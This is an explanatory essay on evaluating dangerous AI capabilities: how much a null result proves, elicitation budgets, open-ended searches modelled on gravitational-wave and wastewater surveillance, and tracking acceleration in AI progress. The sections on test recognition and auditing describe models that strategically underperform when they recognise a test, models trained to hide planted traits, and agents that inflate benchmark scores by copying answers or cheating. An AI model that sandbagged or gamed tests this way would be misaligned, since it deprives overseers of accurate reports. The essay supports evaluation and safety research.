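Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. If a behaviour occurs on 0.001% of prompts, even a negative result from 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds. Developers who worry about such rare behaviour need another kind of evidence.

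A more discriminating procedure can raise the limit on what a negative result can prove with much less effort than adding prompts. Suppose a team of expert testers would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 90%, or 0.11, so a single campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. A benchmark on which dangerous and acceptable models produce harmful output at rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. But if the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one by the first team. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, but they show that interpreting a failed campaign requires the testers' success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

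To estimate how often a procedure finds a capability that is present, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Without one, a failed search may show only that the testers searched poorly. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures find the capability in them.

Evaluators also have to count independent trials rather than prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, so Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as roughly 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the harm rate from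 about 0.6% to about 2%.

Much of this also applies to capabilities. Evaluators can state two hypotheses, measure how often the test succeeds on a positive control, and calculate a likelihood ratio for the alarm rule described earlier. The sample sizes in the table don't apply, because they depend on assumed harm rates and on comparing each rate with half that rate.

Kaur also argues that a reproduced success is strong evidence that a model can produce a given output, while a null result is almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts the testers try. This is correct when successes are rare, as Kaur assumes, but for many capabilities they are common. A system that can do an accountant's job will usually get the accounts right, so 20 failures with suitable tools are strong evidence that a system can't do the job. A security vendor may benefit from the conclusion that expert testing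 is worth more than a large benchmark, but the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check.

### Tests across a scale of danger

Safety teams usually run many tests of varying difficulty on a series of stronger and stronger models. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how likely these teams are to notice when a model crosses a capability threshold.

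They measure danger on a single scale, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in their example. Each test looks for a particular level. A system whose true level is 7 always fails tests for anything higher. Tests for levels up to 7 may detect what it can do or may miss it, depending on how good they are. The function r(y), which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity, describes the quality of testing at each level. In a narrow band of width Δ, the chance of a detection is about r(y) × Δ. (It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1, unlike sensitivity as defined at the start.)

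The evaluators' estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. They miss a crossing if every test between the threshold and the system's true level fails to detect it. To calculate the chance of this, multiply the chances of a miss in all the bands, much as (1 − p)^n multiplies the chances of n failures. As the bands get narrower, the product approaches

miss probability = exp(−A)

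where A is the area under r(y) between the threshold and the system's true level.

In the example, the threshold is 5 and AI systems eventually reach level 10. Bova and colleagues compare a stronger and a weaker test programme, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 fit the results they report. If each programme kept its sensitivity up to level 10, the stronger would almost never miss the crossing and the weaker would miss it about 8% of the time. They then suppose that sensitivity drops to 0.1 in both programmes past level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests.

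| | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity from 5 to 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity from 6 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area A | 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 |
| Chance of never detecting the crossing | about 9% | about 41% |

Most of the stronger programme's advantage comes from its tests just above the threshold. If the threshold were at 8, where both programmes are weak, each would miss the crossing about 82% of the time. The weaker programme could also do better by shifting effort to tests at higher levels. With a sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6 and 0.5 beyond it, it would miss the crossing only about 12% of the time. However, it would usually detect the crossing later and reveal little about the milder dangers that came first. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for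 more severe dangers.

The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so its estimate can only be too low. In practice, contamination and cheating can make the estimate too high. The model also assumes a single scale of danger, but a system may be much better at cyberattacks than at biology, so a safety team would need a separate curve for each area.

The model also treats misses at different levels as independent, but a faulty harness shared by every test would make misses more likely than calculated. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer test sensitivities from real evaluations. The 9% and 41% illustrate how a gap in testing affects detection, not how often actual programmes miss a capability.

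### Models that could have done more

A null result is also weak evidence if testers gave the model less help than a determined user would. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lists common ways to improve a trained model's performance. Testers can improve the prompts, provide tools such as a command line or web access, or generate several answers and choose the best. They can also use agent software that guides the model through repeated improvements, or have several copies criticise each other's work. The protocol cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

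Many tests stop an agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it reasons and acts. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets had seldom helped older models much, because those models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

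In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI measured how token budget affects a model's time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. On cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models at the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no successes, even though at least one model could complete the attack with a larger budget.

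A low token limit affects long tasks most because they use more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones a safety team cares about most.

A larger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation is most useful when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI's cyber results come from fairly small samples, and results from METR suggest that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

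The result also depends on how testers divide the budget. One long attempt gives the agent time to find and correct its mistakes, while several short ones increase the chance that at least one works. Ten short attempts may all fail if the task needs a long one.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the test protocol can make a score stop rising as the budget grows, even if the model has not reached its limit. For example, an agent that runs out of room for its notes may gain nothing from another 40 million tokens. To avoid this, AISI gave models a tool that condensed their work history so that they could keep track of more of it. A plateau is better evidence of a real limit if it appears in more than one harness.

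A model may fail a test because its developer trained it to refuse that kind of request, and a simple pass rate does not distinguish refusal from inability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, might remove the refusals or teach the model the format of the task. A negative result for the released version therefore gives limited reassurance about what someone with a copy of the model could do after fine-tuning it.

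Testers can have good reasons for a low token limit. AISI capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. It says that the cap and its simple agent software "artificially" lower success rates. Such a test is suitable for comparing models but can't show that a dangerous capability is absent.

Cost is a weaker reason to set a low token limit. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is sensible for estimating what a task costs. But an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay far more, so a safety team should also test with larger budgets.

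### Models that recognise a test

A null result can mislead even when evaluators provide every tool and a large budget, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform. Bova and colleagues describe an evaluation by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, in which some models strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. They add that Apollo was confident it could detect deception in the situations it had set up, but much less sure about deception in general. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model had recognised a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

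A model may recognise a test and still do the task as well as it can. It may also recognise a test without showing any sign of it. A rise in test awareness is a reason to trust null results less, but it can't show how much capability a particular test missed.

Kaur's method gives a rough idea of how much underperformance could weaken a null result. Suppose a procedure finds the capability in 90% of reference models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that don't. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 10% ÷ 90%, or 0.11, which looks like strong evidence of absence. If a model with the capability underperforms, so that the procedure finds it only 30% of the time, the ratio is 70% ÷ 90%, or 0.78, and the evidence is about as weak as the 520 prompts in Kaur's example. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises one run as a test will probably recognise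 the next, so the results are not independent.

A low score alone is poor evidence of deliberate underperformance. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though they did better overall. If evaluators have specific reasons to suspect deliberate underperformance and can't resolve them, they should report the result as inconclusive. Positive results don't have this problem if the scoring is sound, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

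### How to word a negative finding

"The model cannot break into company networks" is a much broader claim than any of these tests can support. A safety team could instead write something like this:

> Version 2.1 of the model made three attempts to break into each of 20 simulated company networks, using the harness and tools listed in the appendix and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All 60 attempts failed. A reference model with the capability succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts under the same conditions. We are 95% confident that version 2.1's success rate on networks of this kind is below 14%. We found no sign of underperformance but cannot exclude it. This finding expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if the model, harness or tools change.

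The first sentence identifies the system and the effort spent testing it. AISI asks evaluators to publish token limits, turn limits, cost caps and time limits so that readers can tell whether the model was weak or the test was too restrictive. The team should also say whether the model was still making progress when its budget ran out. If two models both score zero, one that got halfway into most networks before reaching the limit is more worrying than one that never got past the first step.

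The reference model shows that the test can detect the capability. A model of similar ability would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 60 attempts. A model with a much lower success rate could easily have failed them all, so the team should also report an upper bound on the success rate. If all 60 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 5%. But if a model that fails once on a network always fails on it, the 60 attempts amount to only 20 independent trials and the bound is 14%. Without an estimate of the correlation, the team should publish the higher figure.

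Whether 14% is low enough depends on the threat. If attackers can make hundreds of attempts, even a 1% success rate may matter, and the team would need about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. The team should choose the smallest rate that matters before running the test. Otherwise, it may be tempted to choose a rate that the results already rule out. If it can't run enough attempts, it should report that the test is inconclusive and state what other evidence it is relying on.

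Developers often leave out basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of events and an exact number of trials. Even exact counts can mislead when the units differ. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers could not work out how often a single response would be harmful, which is what matters to users.

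A negative finding needs an expiry date because it can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. When the price of tokens halves, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money. The team should therefore renew the finding when prices fall substantially or someone publishes a better harness, without waiting for the developer to release a new model.

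## Looking for a capability nobody has specified

A fixed test can only reveal a capability that someone thought to test for. A model that became good at something nobody had listed could get a reassuring result on every safety test. Physicists searching for gravitational waves from events they can't model have a similar problem, as do public health researchers looking for viruses nobody has seen before. Parts of their methods could work for AI, although AI evaluators have much less data.

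### Excess power in two detectors at once

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO, the US observatory that searches for them, has detectors about 3,000 km apart in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. When physicists know what a wave should look like, they search by comparing the data with calculated waveforms called templates. This kind of search resembles a fixed test. They can't reliably predict the waveform for events such as supernovae, so they also run a burst search, which assumes very little about the signal's shape.

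A burst search divides the data by time and frequency and looks for patches with more power than usual. Most of these patches are glitches, brief disturbances in the instrument or its surroundings. A real gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it reaches the two detectors within about 10 milliseconds of each other and produces similar waveforms in both. The search therefore ranks events by their strength and by how well the two records match.

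Requiring a match removes nearly all the glitches. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, gives an example in which each detector has one glitch an hour, lasting 10 milliseconds. The rate of chance matches is roughly the two glitch rates multiplied together, times the sum of the two durations:

(1/3,600 per second) × (1/3,600 per second) × 0.02 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per second

That is about one false match every 20 years.

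Real glitches vary too much for such a simple formula, so physicists measure the rate of chance matches. Because they can't shield a detector from gravitational waves to record pure noise, they shift one detector's record by a whole number of seconds, far more than 10 milliseconds, and run the search again. The same wave can no longer appear in both records at the same time, so any match is a coincidence. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*, repeated this more than 1.6 million times with 16 days of data, which gave them the equivalent of 67,400 years of background.

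On 14 September 2015 the burst search picked up the first directly detected gravitational waves, flagging the signal within three minutes of the data arriving. The team had sorted events into three classes by shape, and no chance match in the signal's class was as strong in all 67,400 years of background data. Correcting for the three classes gave a false-alarm rate of less than one in 22,500 years. The template search also found the signal, with a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years, according to Abbott's *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016).

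The burst search's false-alarm rate depended on how events were divided into classes. When Abbott and colleagues merged two of the classes, four chance matches were stronger than the signal, and the rate became one in 8,400 years. All four came from a familiar type of glitch, so the physicists had a good reason to keep the classes separate. AI evaluators who sort unusual results into groups should define the groups before they see the results, or they may choose groups that make a favourite result seem rare.

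A wide search also finds oddities by chance, as with the enzyme candidates. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) reports a 59% chance that noise alone would produce an event as significant as the best candidate.

To copy this method, AI evaluators would first need to estimate how much ordinary models differ in their scores and behaviour. They would also need two kinds of evidence that go wrong for different reasons, such as unexpected successes on new tasks and unusual steps in transcripts of other work. Instead of the time shift, they could pair one model's task results with another model's transcripts and count how often both look unusual. If 10% of ordinary models look unusual on each kind of evidence, about 1% of the mismatched pairs would look unusual on both.

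Requiring two kinds of evidence to agree also causes misses. *GW070605* (2026) describes a signal in old LIGO data that earlier searches missed because they required two instruments to detect it. A newer method found it in data from a single detector. It turned out to be an artificial signal that LIGO staff had planted and never documented. Very strong evidence of one kind therefore deserves a closer look even when the other kind shows nothing.

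### The Big Dog

LIGO and the Italian detector Virgo have used fake signals to test their software and their scientists. A small team could secretly add one by moving the detectors' mirrors, and everyone else knew only that this might happen.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. It seemed to come from near the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They estimated a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years, wrote a journal article and voted to submit it if the envelope listing any planted signals was empty. The envelope listed the signal as a simulated merger. The one in 7,000 figure came from the template search, so the exercise mainly tested how the collaboration handled a discovery.

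The Big Dog also exposed a weakness in the time-shift method. The Hanford signal stayed in the data during the shifts and sometimes matched an ordinary glitch at Livingston, which made strong chance matches look more common than they were. When the scientists removed the signal, they found no chance match as strong. An extrapolation then suggested a false-alarm rate about a hundred times lower, according to *Gravitational Waves*. But if a candidate is really a glitch, removing it could exaggerate its importance.

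In an earlier exercise, a team searching for gravitational waves left a planted signal off its main list. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) explains that the team's data-quality rule had rejected that stretch of data because of ground motion at the Livingston detector. AI evaluators who discard strange runs as broken could miss a new capability in the same way.

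A planted case can be faulty too. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) reports that the planted Big Dog signal had the wrong sign at the two LIGO sites, which made it inconsistent with the signal at Virgo, and that a software bug had removed part of the waveform. These mistakes caused some of the puzzles that had worried the scientists.

An evaluator could turn the positive control from the previous section into a blind test by hiding a model with a known but unusual capability among ordinary models and asking a second team to report anything unexpected. The evaluator should keep a record of the planted model and check it for flaws that would reveal that it was planted.

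### Sequencing everything in wastewater

Most wastewater monitoring tests for known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads genetic material from everything in the sample. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed doing this continuously and counting short sequence fragments called k-mers. A fragment whose numbers grow exponentially might belong to a spreading virus, even one new to science.

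Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads this work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, described its methods in a conference talk. The main one looks for sequencing reads in which one part matches a known virus and the rest doesn't, a possible sign of genetic engineering. The team was also close to being able to detect known sequences that become more common. The methods that assume least about the virus were furthest from routine use. Tracking growth without a list of known sequences needed more data than the team had, and recognising a sequence simply because it is new remained a research problem.

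Wastewater monitoring needs so much data because the signal is tiny. When 1% of people have caught COVID-19 in the past week, Kaufman estimates that about one in ten million reads from wastewater comes from the virus. A sample of a billion reads would then contain about 100 viral reads, or about 10 if only 0.1% of people had caught it. He thinks a system costing around $10 million a year could detect a novel pathogen before one in 1,000 people had been infected, though he stresses that the estimate is uncertain.

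Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues show how uncertain such figures can be in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They combined wastewater data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. Detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at one site before 1% of people had been infected would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year, depending on which study's data they used. For a target of 0.01%, the range was $2 million to over $1 billion. Differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap. Similarly, a search for an AI capability that works well in one harness may do badly in another.

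Laboratories can cut the cost with an enrichment panel, which picks out genetic material from about 40 listed respiratory viruses. The panel made detection 24 to 29 times cheaper for the 0.01% target, but it can reduce sensitivity to viruses that aren't on the list. Benchmarks involve a similar compromise, because they measure listed abilities cheaply but reveal little about others. That is a reason to explore a new model widely before spending the whole budget on fixed tests.

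SecureBio also planted signals by adding virus particles with engineered genomes to raw sewage. Its junction search achieved 79% to 89% of the best possible performance. Results from real outbreaks are harder to interpret. SecureBio (2026) reported that its partners had identified a single measles case in an area of more than a million people and had detected measles 21 times in total, but acknowledged that measuring sensitivity would require knowing how many cases the system had missed.

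An alarm also has to arrive in time. SecureBio has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. If infections doubled every four days, they would increase about elevenfold in fourteen days but only 1.7-fold in three.

Wastewater monitoring is less useful when an outbreak would be obvious anyway. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare it with wearable sensors and symptom reports. Wastewater monitoring was the fastest, but it lost some of its advantage for highly transmissible diseases and for diseases with more symptoms. Open-ended searches of AI models are probably also most valuable for finding abilities that ordinary users wouldn't notice.

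Applying the growth method to agents' transcripts would mean counting different behaviours each week and looking for any that become more common. This would complement trend monitoring, which follows measures chosen in advance. But behaviours are harder to count than viruses, because a virus keeps nearly the same sequence as it spreads, whereas someone has to decide whether two transcripts show the same behaviour. A behaviour may also become more common only because users have started asking for it.

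### Open-ended searches of AI models

AI researchers have begun to automate exploration. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model acts as a "scientist" and generates tasks for another, the "subject". Each family of tasks tests one ability, such as basic string manipulation, and includes instructions and several specific examples. The scientist then uses the subject's results to propose further tasks that might reveal surprising successes or failures. Another model can grade answers that have no simple scoring rule.

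This method can try far more tasks than a human team, but it won't find an ability if the scientist model never proposes a task that requires it. The same model can fill both roles, which makes shared blind spots likely. Automated judging relies on good solutions often being easier to recognise than to produce, and this is least dependable for advanced work that few people can check. Evaluators should treat the output as a list of abilities to test properly.

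*Hodoscope* (2026) describes software that searches transcripts of AI agents at work for behaviours nobody has listed beforehand. The software compares groups of transcripts and highlights behaviours that are much more common in one group than in others. A human reviewer then decides which of them matter. This is similar to a burst search, although the researchers took the idea from unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data.

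The software helped uncover a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark. Agents could recover the correct code from past versions left in the project files, and this had inflated the scores of five models. Finding this false positive in programming ability was useful, but it isn't the same as finding a new capability. A single success also doesn't show how many behaviours the method misses.

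Most other anomaly searches have had narrower aims. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines anomaly detection as finding departures from an agent's normal or expected behaviour. It sorts studies by whether they look for execution failures, safety risks or both. A system that looks only for these could miss an agent that became unexpectedly good at something, because the agent would not have failed or broken a safety rule.

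### Models with a planted trait

Researchers have given models hidden traits to test whether auditors can find them. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of these models and compares auditing tools on them. Its models were trained not to reveal their traits when asked, because otherwise the test would be too easy.

They also cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In other work they cite, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

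*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how to set up an exercise in detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In a trial round, one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team had 40 person-hours to analyse all five on eight tasks. The trial also let the organisers check that no information leaked between the teams. For the final round, they gave the harmless models distracting behaviours so that odd behaviour alone would no longer identify a sandbagger.

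These exercises come closer to the Big Dog than anything else described here, but in the sandbagging trial the auditors already had in mind the type of trait they were testing for. To measure how well auditors can find unspecified capabilities, the organisers would have to plant something the auditors had no particular reason to expect, such as fluency in an invented language, and include rounds with nothing planted.

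### Where the analogies fail

LIGO could turn 16 days of data into 67,400 years of background because noise at one moment is largely unrelated to noise a few seconds later. AI evaluators may have only 30 comparable models. They could form 870 mismatched pairs, but would still have information about only 30 models. If none of the 30 set off a false alarm, the exact bound from the previous section would still allow an actual false-positive rate as high as 10%.

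Many of these models also share some training data, so their errors are related. If they belonged to families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a family, Kaur's correction for similar prompts would count them as only 10 independent models and raise the bound to 26%. Evaluators have many more transcripts than models, so they can estimate normal variation much better when searching for unusual runs of a single model than for an unusual model.

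Mixing evidence from different models also hides shared flaws, such as the leaked questions that weakened the three-test rule earlier. If leaks made 5% of ordinary models look unusual on both kinds of evidence, the actual false-alarm rate would be at least 5%, but the estimate from mismatched pairs could still be 1%. LIGO physicists have the same problem with disturbances that reach both detectors, but they can look for them with seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors. AI evaluators would have to search for leaks and shared software faults directly.

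A clean background is harder to obtain for AI. If 6 of the 30 reference models already have the capability and nobody has noticed, a new model with the same capability will look fairly normal. *Hodoscope* has a similar limitation, since a behaviour common to every group wouldn't stand out. Evaluators could limit the reference set to old models they're confident lack the capability, but a new model will differ from those in many harmless ways, which may cause constant false alarms.

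The object of the search may also react to being observed. A gravitational wave can't evade a detector, but someone could engineer a virus to evade sequencing, and SecureBio plans to test its system against such attempts. An AI model that recognises a test might underperform. Because the same model produces both the task results and the transcripts, both could fail to show the capability.

In this table, "analogy" means that the proposal is based only on the comparison with physics or public health.

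| Method in the other science | Counterpart for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Burst search | Find behaviours that are unusually common in one group of transcripts | Proposed and tried in *Hodoscope* |
| Sequencing everything | Have one model invent tasks for another before fixed testing | Proposed in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* |
| Planted signals | Hide models with a known trait among ordinary ones | Tried for hidden objectives and sandbagging; an analogy for unspecified capabilities |
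| Agreement between detectors | Require two kinds of evidence that go wrong for different reasons | Analogy |
| Time shifts | Pair one model's task results with another's transcripts | Analogy |
| Exponential growth of fragments | Count behaviours in transcripts each week | Analogy |

When an open-ended search flags a possible capability, evaluators should write a criterion for it and test the model on new tasks, because the data that suggested the capability can't also confirm it. Astrobiologists similarly use graded confidence scales to separate a first hint of life from a confirmed finding. If the model passes, evaluators can add the test to their fixed set and check later models with little effort, as a laboratory can add a newly discovered virus to its enrichment panel.

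## Watching for a change in the rate of progress

Besides running open-ended searches for strange behaviour in a model, evaluators can look for the model's effect on later models. If an AI system is very good at AI research, its developer's later systems should improve faster than usual, whatever form the ability takes and whether or not anyone has a test for it. Some proposals are therefore based on the pace of progress rather than a fixed level of ability.

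According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason to watch the rate of progress, which is that a benchmark may track how quickly capabilities are changing even if it misses important parts of real work and so can't establish how capable a system is.

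This approach can miss a capable AI researcher, because the trend stays straight if the developer doesn't use it or lacks the computing power for its experiments. The warning also comes late, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model existed.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Scores on most benchmarks rise every few months anyway, so one impressive new model is weak evidence that the pace has changed. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether, and when, the process behind a series of measurements has changed. One of its standard tools is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection. The chart adds up small departures from the usual rate, so a run of slightly high readings can raise an alarm even if no single reading would.

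For monthly gains on a capability index, the running sum S in month t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is the gain that month, μ is the usual monthly gain and k is an allowance, normally half the increase that evaluators want to catch. The sum starts at zero, and evaluators raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a slow year doesn't build up a debt that later fast months have to repay.

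In this invented example, an index usually rises by 1 point a month, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and evaluators want to detect a doubling to 2 points. They set h at 4 and k at 0.5, so each month they add the gain minus 1.5 to a running total. The pace doubles at the start of month 5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
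| Running sum | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The alarm sounds in month 10, after six months at the faster pace. The sum was last at zero in month 4, so the evaluators would correctly date the change to month 5. If they had set h at 2, the alarm would have sounded in month 8, but they would also have had many more false alarms. The averages below assume that monthly gains are independent and follow a bell curve.

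| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection lag after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 years | 4.4 months |
| 3 | about 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | about 28 years | 8.4 months |
| 5 | about 78 years | 10.4 months |

An agency that followed ten developers on five independent benchmarks each would have 50 charts. A limit of 4 would then produce a false alarm about every seven months, even though it looks safe for one chart.

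Capability readings arrive at irregular intervals because each one depends on a developer finishing a better model. Errors in the measured gains also aren't independent. If a test overrates one model, that model's gain looks too large and the next model's looks too small. Evaluators can handle both problems by simulating the chart on past data, but they rarely have many past models to use.

### What the real series show

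Most published analyses look back over a whole series instead of running a live chart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024, in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete.

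Trying every possible date for a bend and reporting the best one creates the selection problem described earlier. Epoch AI reduced this risk by fitting several kinds of curve and checking how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four metrics. On those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

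The change in the rate of progress in 2024 is fairly well established, but its estimated size depends on where the data series starts, as METR's January 2026 estimates show.

| Start of the series | Doubling time of the 50% time horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR corrected its method two months later, which cut some recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the shorter doubling times are probably a little too short. The 196-day doubling time also includes the recent years of faster progress, so comparing it with the 89-day one understates how much the pace changed.

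A chart that starts too late can hide an acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A chart starting then would show no acceleration, although models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of scale. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice as much progress. The tests behind the score also change. In July 2026, Epoch AI announced 13 more benchmarks for its collection in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven of which feed into the index. Anterola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the slope of the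 ECI is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but would repeat that check whenever Epoch adds new ones. A cautious evaluator would publish the trend with and without the additions.

A test suite that is too easy also hides acceleration, because strong models all score near the top. By May 2026 METR's suite had only a few tasks that frontier models couldn't complete, and in June cheating left METR without a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore lose the ability to measure the rate of progress just when it starts to change.

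### Thresholds based on the pace

Three large developers already have thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's refers to a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's requires the rate of progress to double, plausibly due in substantial part to the automation of research.

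Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that fits all three: AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Three months at that pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at Anthropic's threshold of twice the usual pace produces 24 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. Achieving the same extra progress in a quarter of the time takes a more capable AI, so a company that accepts the twofold threshold should have no objection to the fivefold one as a minimum.

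To apply the rule, evaluators take a company's newest frontier model, with score C₂ at time t₂, and the company's most recent earlier frontier model that is at least three months older, with score C₁ at time t₁. The company has crossed the threshold if

[(C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)] ÷ r₀ ≥ 5

where r₀ is the company's baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues would measure r₀ over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If the baseline moved forward each year, it would rise along with the acceleration, and progress could speed up enormously without ever breaking the trend.

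They tested the rule on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its April 2026 system card includes a trend analysis on Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks and isn't comparable with Epoch's. Mythos Preview scored 161. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier and scored 145, because Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months older than Mythos Preview. The score rose at a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with a baseline of about 16 points a year from two Claude models released in 2024 and early 2025. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5.

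Anterola and colleagues had to extract the scores from a PDF, so the scores may be slightly off. Even if all four were off by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be only about 3.4.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, barely above the recent trend of about 15. But the rule uses an older baseline, the industry's rate of 8 points a year before April 2024. OpenAI's rate was about twice that, and Astra would have needed a score of about 193 to cross the threshold.

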